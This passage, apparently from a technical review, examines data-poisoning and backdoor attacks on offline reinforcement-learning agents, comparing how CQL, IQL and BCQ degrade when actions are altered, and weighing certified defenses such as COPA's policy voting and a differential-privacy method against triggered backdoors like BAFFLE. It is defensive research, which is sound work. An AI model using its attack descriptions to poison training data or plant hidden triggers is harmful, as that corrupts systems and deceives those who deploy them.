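| Hopper | CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 23.4 | 78% |
| Hopper | IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 24.2 | 75% |
| Walker2d | IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 25.7 | 77% |

IQL has almost no advantage here. On Hopper, it ends within a point of CQL whether the attacker picks the actions at random or by Shapley value. This is the clearest recent evidence against treating IQL as generally robust to altered actions. It also fits the behavior cloning result, in which consistently bad actions did much more harm than noise. But He and colleagues do not state what share of the actions they replaced, and a very large share would make all the learners fail and hide any difference between them.

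Choosing actions carefully made little difference for BCQ but a large one for IQL on Walker2d. Access to rewards would sometimes help the attacker slightly. For CQL on HalfCheetah, choosing actions with a reward-based estimate of their advantage gave a score of 17.4, lower than the 18.7 from Shapley values.

### Certified training

Certified training aims to guarantee a level of performance against every attack up to a given size, whereas attack experiments measure only the damage done by particular attacks. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such method for offline reinforcement learning. It assigns each trajectory to one of, for example, 50 groups based on the trajectory's own content, trains a separate policy on each group, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. Adding or removing one trajectory can change only one policy, so $K$ such changes cannot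 overturn an action that leads by more than $2K$ votes. With 50 policies, the guarantee can cover at most about 25 changes, however large the dataset is.

Wu and colleagues also compute a minimum total reward by searching through every sequence of actions that the poison could cause. The search requires a deterministic environment with few possible actions. They tested three discrete-action learners (DQN, QR-DQN and C51) on two Atari games and a simple driving task. The method does not apply to continuous torques, so it cannot guarantee a minimum reward for the robot agents in the backdoor experiments.

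Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction with differential privacy, a technique originally meant to keep a model from revealing individual training examples. During training, they cap the influence of each record or trajectory and add random noise to the updates. Changing up to $r$ of them can then shift the probabilities of different trained policies only by a limited amount. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, one version of the guarantee is

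$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J_{\text{clean}} - b\,\delta),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\varepsilon$ grows with $r$, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare failures. Ignoring $\delta$, the guarantee preserves half the return when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.69.

The best-known result, from Liu and colleagues, is that performance falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The 7% is rounded from 7.17% of trajectories in the Atari game Freeway, and the figure for Breakout is 2.05%. The comparison with COPA is doubtful because Liu and colleagues list 976 Freeway trajectories, and 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The two percentages probably come from datasets of different sizes. A fairer comparison is the largest number of trajectories that can be poisoned while the agent's action in some state is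 guaranteed not to change. With DQN on Freeway and similar clean performance, that number is 66 for Liu and colleagues' method and 13 for COPA.

Liu and colleagues certify only one of the four main learners in the backdoor studies, IQL, on HalfCheetah. Their noisy training lowered its clean return from 96.5 to 87.0 in their units. The guaranteed return is 48.8 with 10% of the trajectories poisoned and 23.2 with 20%. Actual attacks did less damage than these guarantees allow. The return was 68.5 after flipping the rewards in 10% of the trajectories and 61.0 after flipping them in 20%.

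A poisoned trajectory is also very different from a poisoned record. BAFFLE poisons a random 10% of records, or about 100 in every 1,000-step trajectory, so every trajectory is poisoned and any trajectory limit is exceeded. Liu and colleagues report that the tolerable number of scattered poisoned records is only about ten times that of poisoned trajectories. On Freeway, that would be roughly 700 records out of 2 million, or 0.035%. The 7% figure is relevant to an attacker who contributes whole episodes, as in Wang and colleagues' study, but not to one who edits records throughout the file.

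Neither certification study tests triggered states, and their return guarantees are for clean environments. COPA's voting rule could still help against a trigger, because a developer can count the votes for any observation while the agent is running, without knowing whether the observation contains a trigger. If the leading action is ahead by enough votes, a small number of poisoned trajectories cannot have determined the choice.

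Liu and colleagues' proof appears to cover triggered return as well. Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can change any bounded measurement of the trained policy, including its return when the trigger appears on a fixed schedule. A poisoned agent would therefore earn at least the guaranteed fraction of what a cleanly trained agent earns under the same trigger. BAFFLE's trigger barely affected cleanly trained agents when it appeared every 20 steps, so for a trigger like that the guarantee would be nearly as strong as the one for clean return. It would hold only for agents trained with the added noise, and only while the poison stayed within the certified limits.
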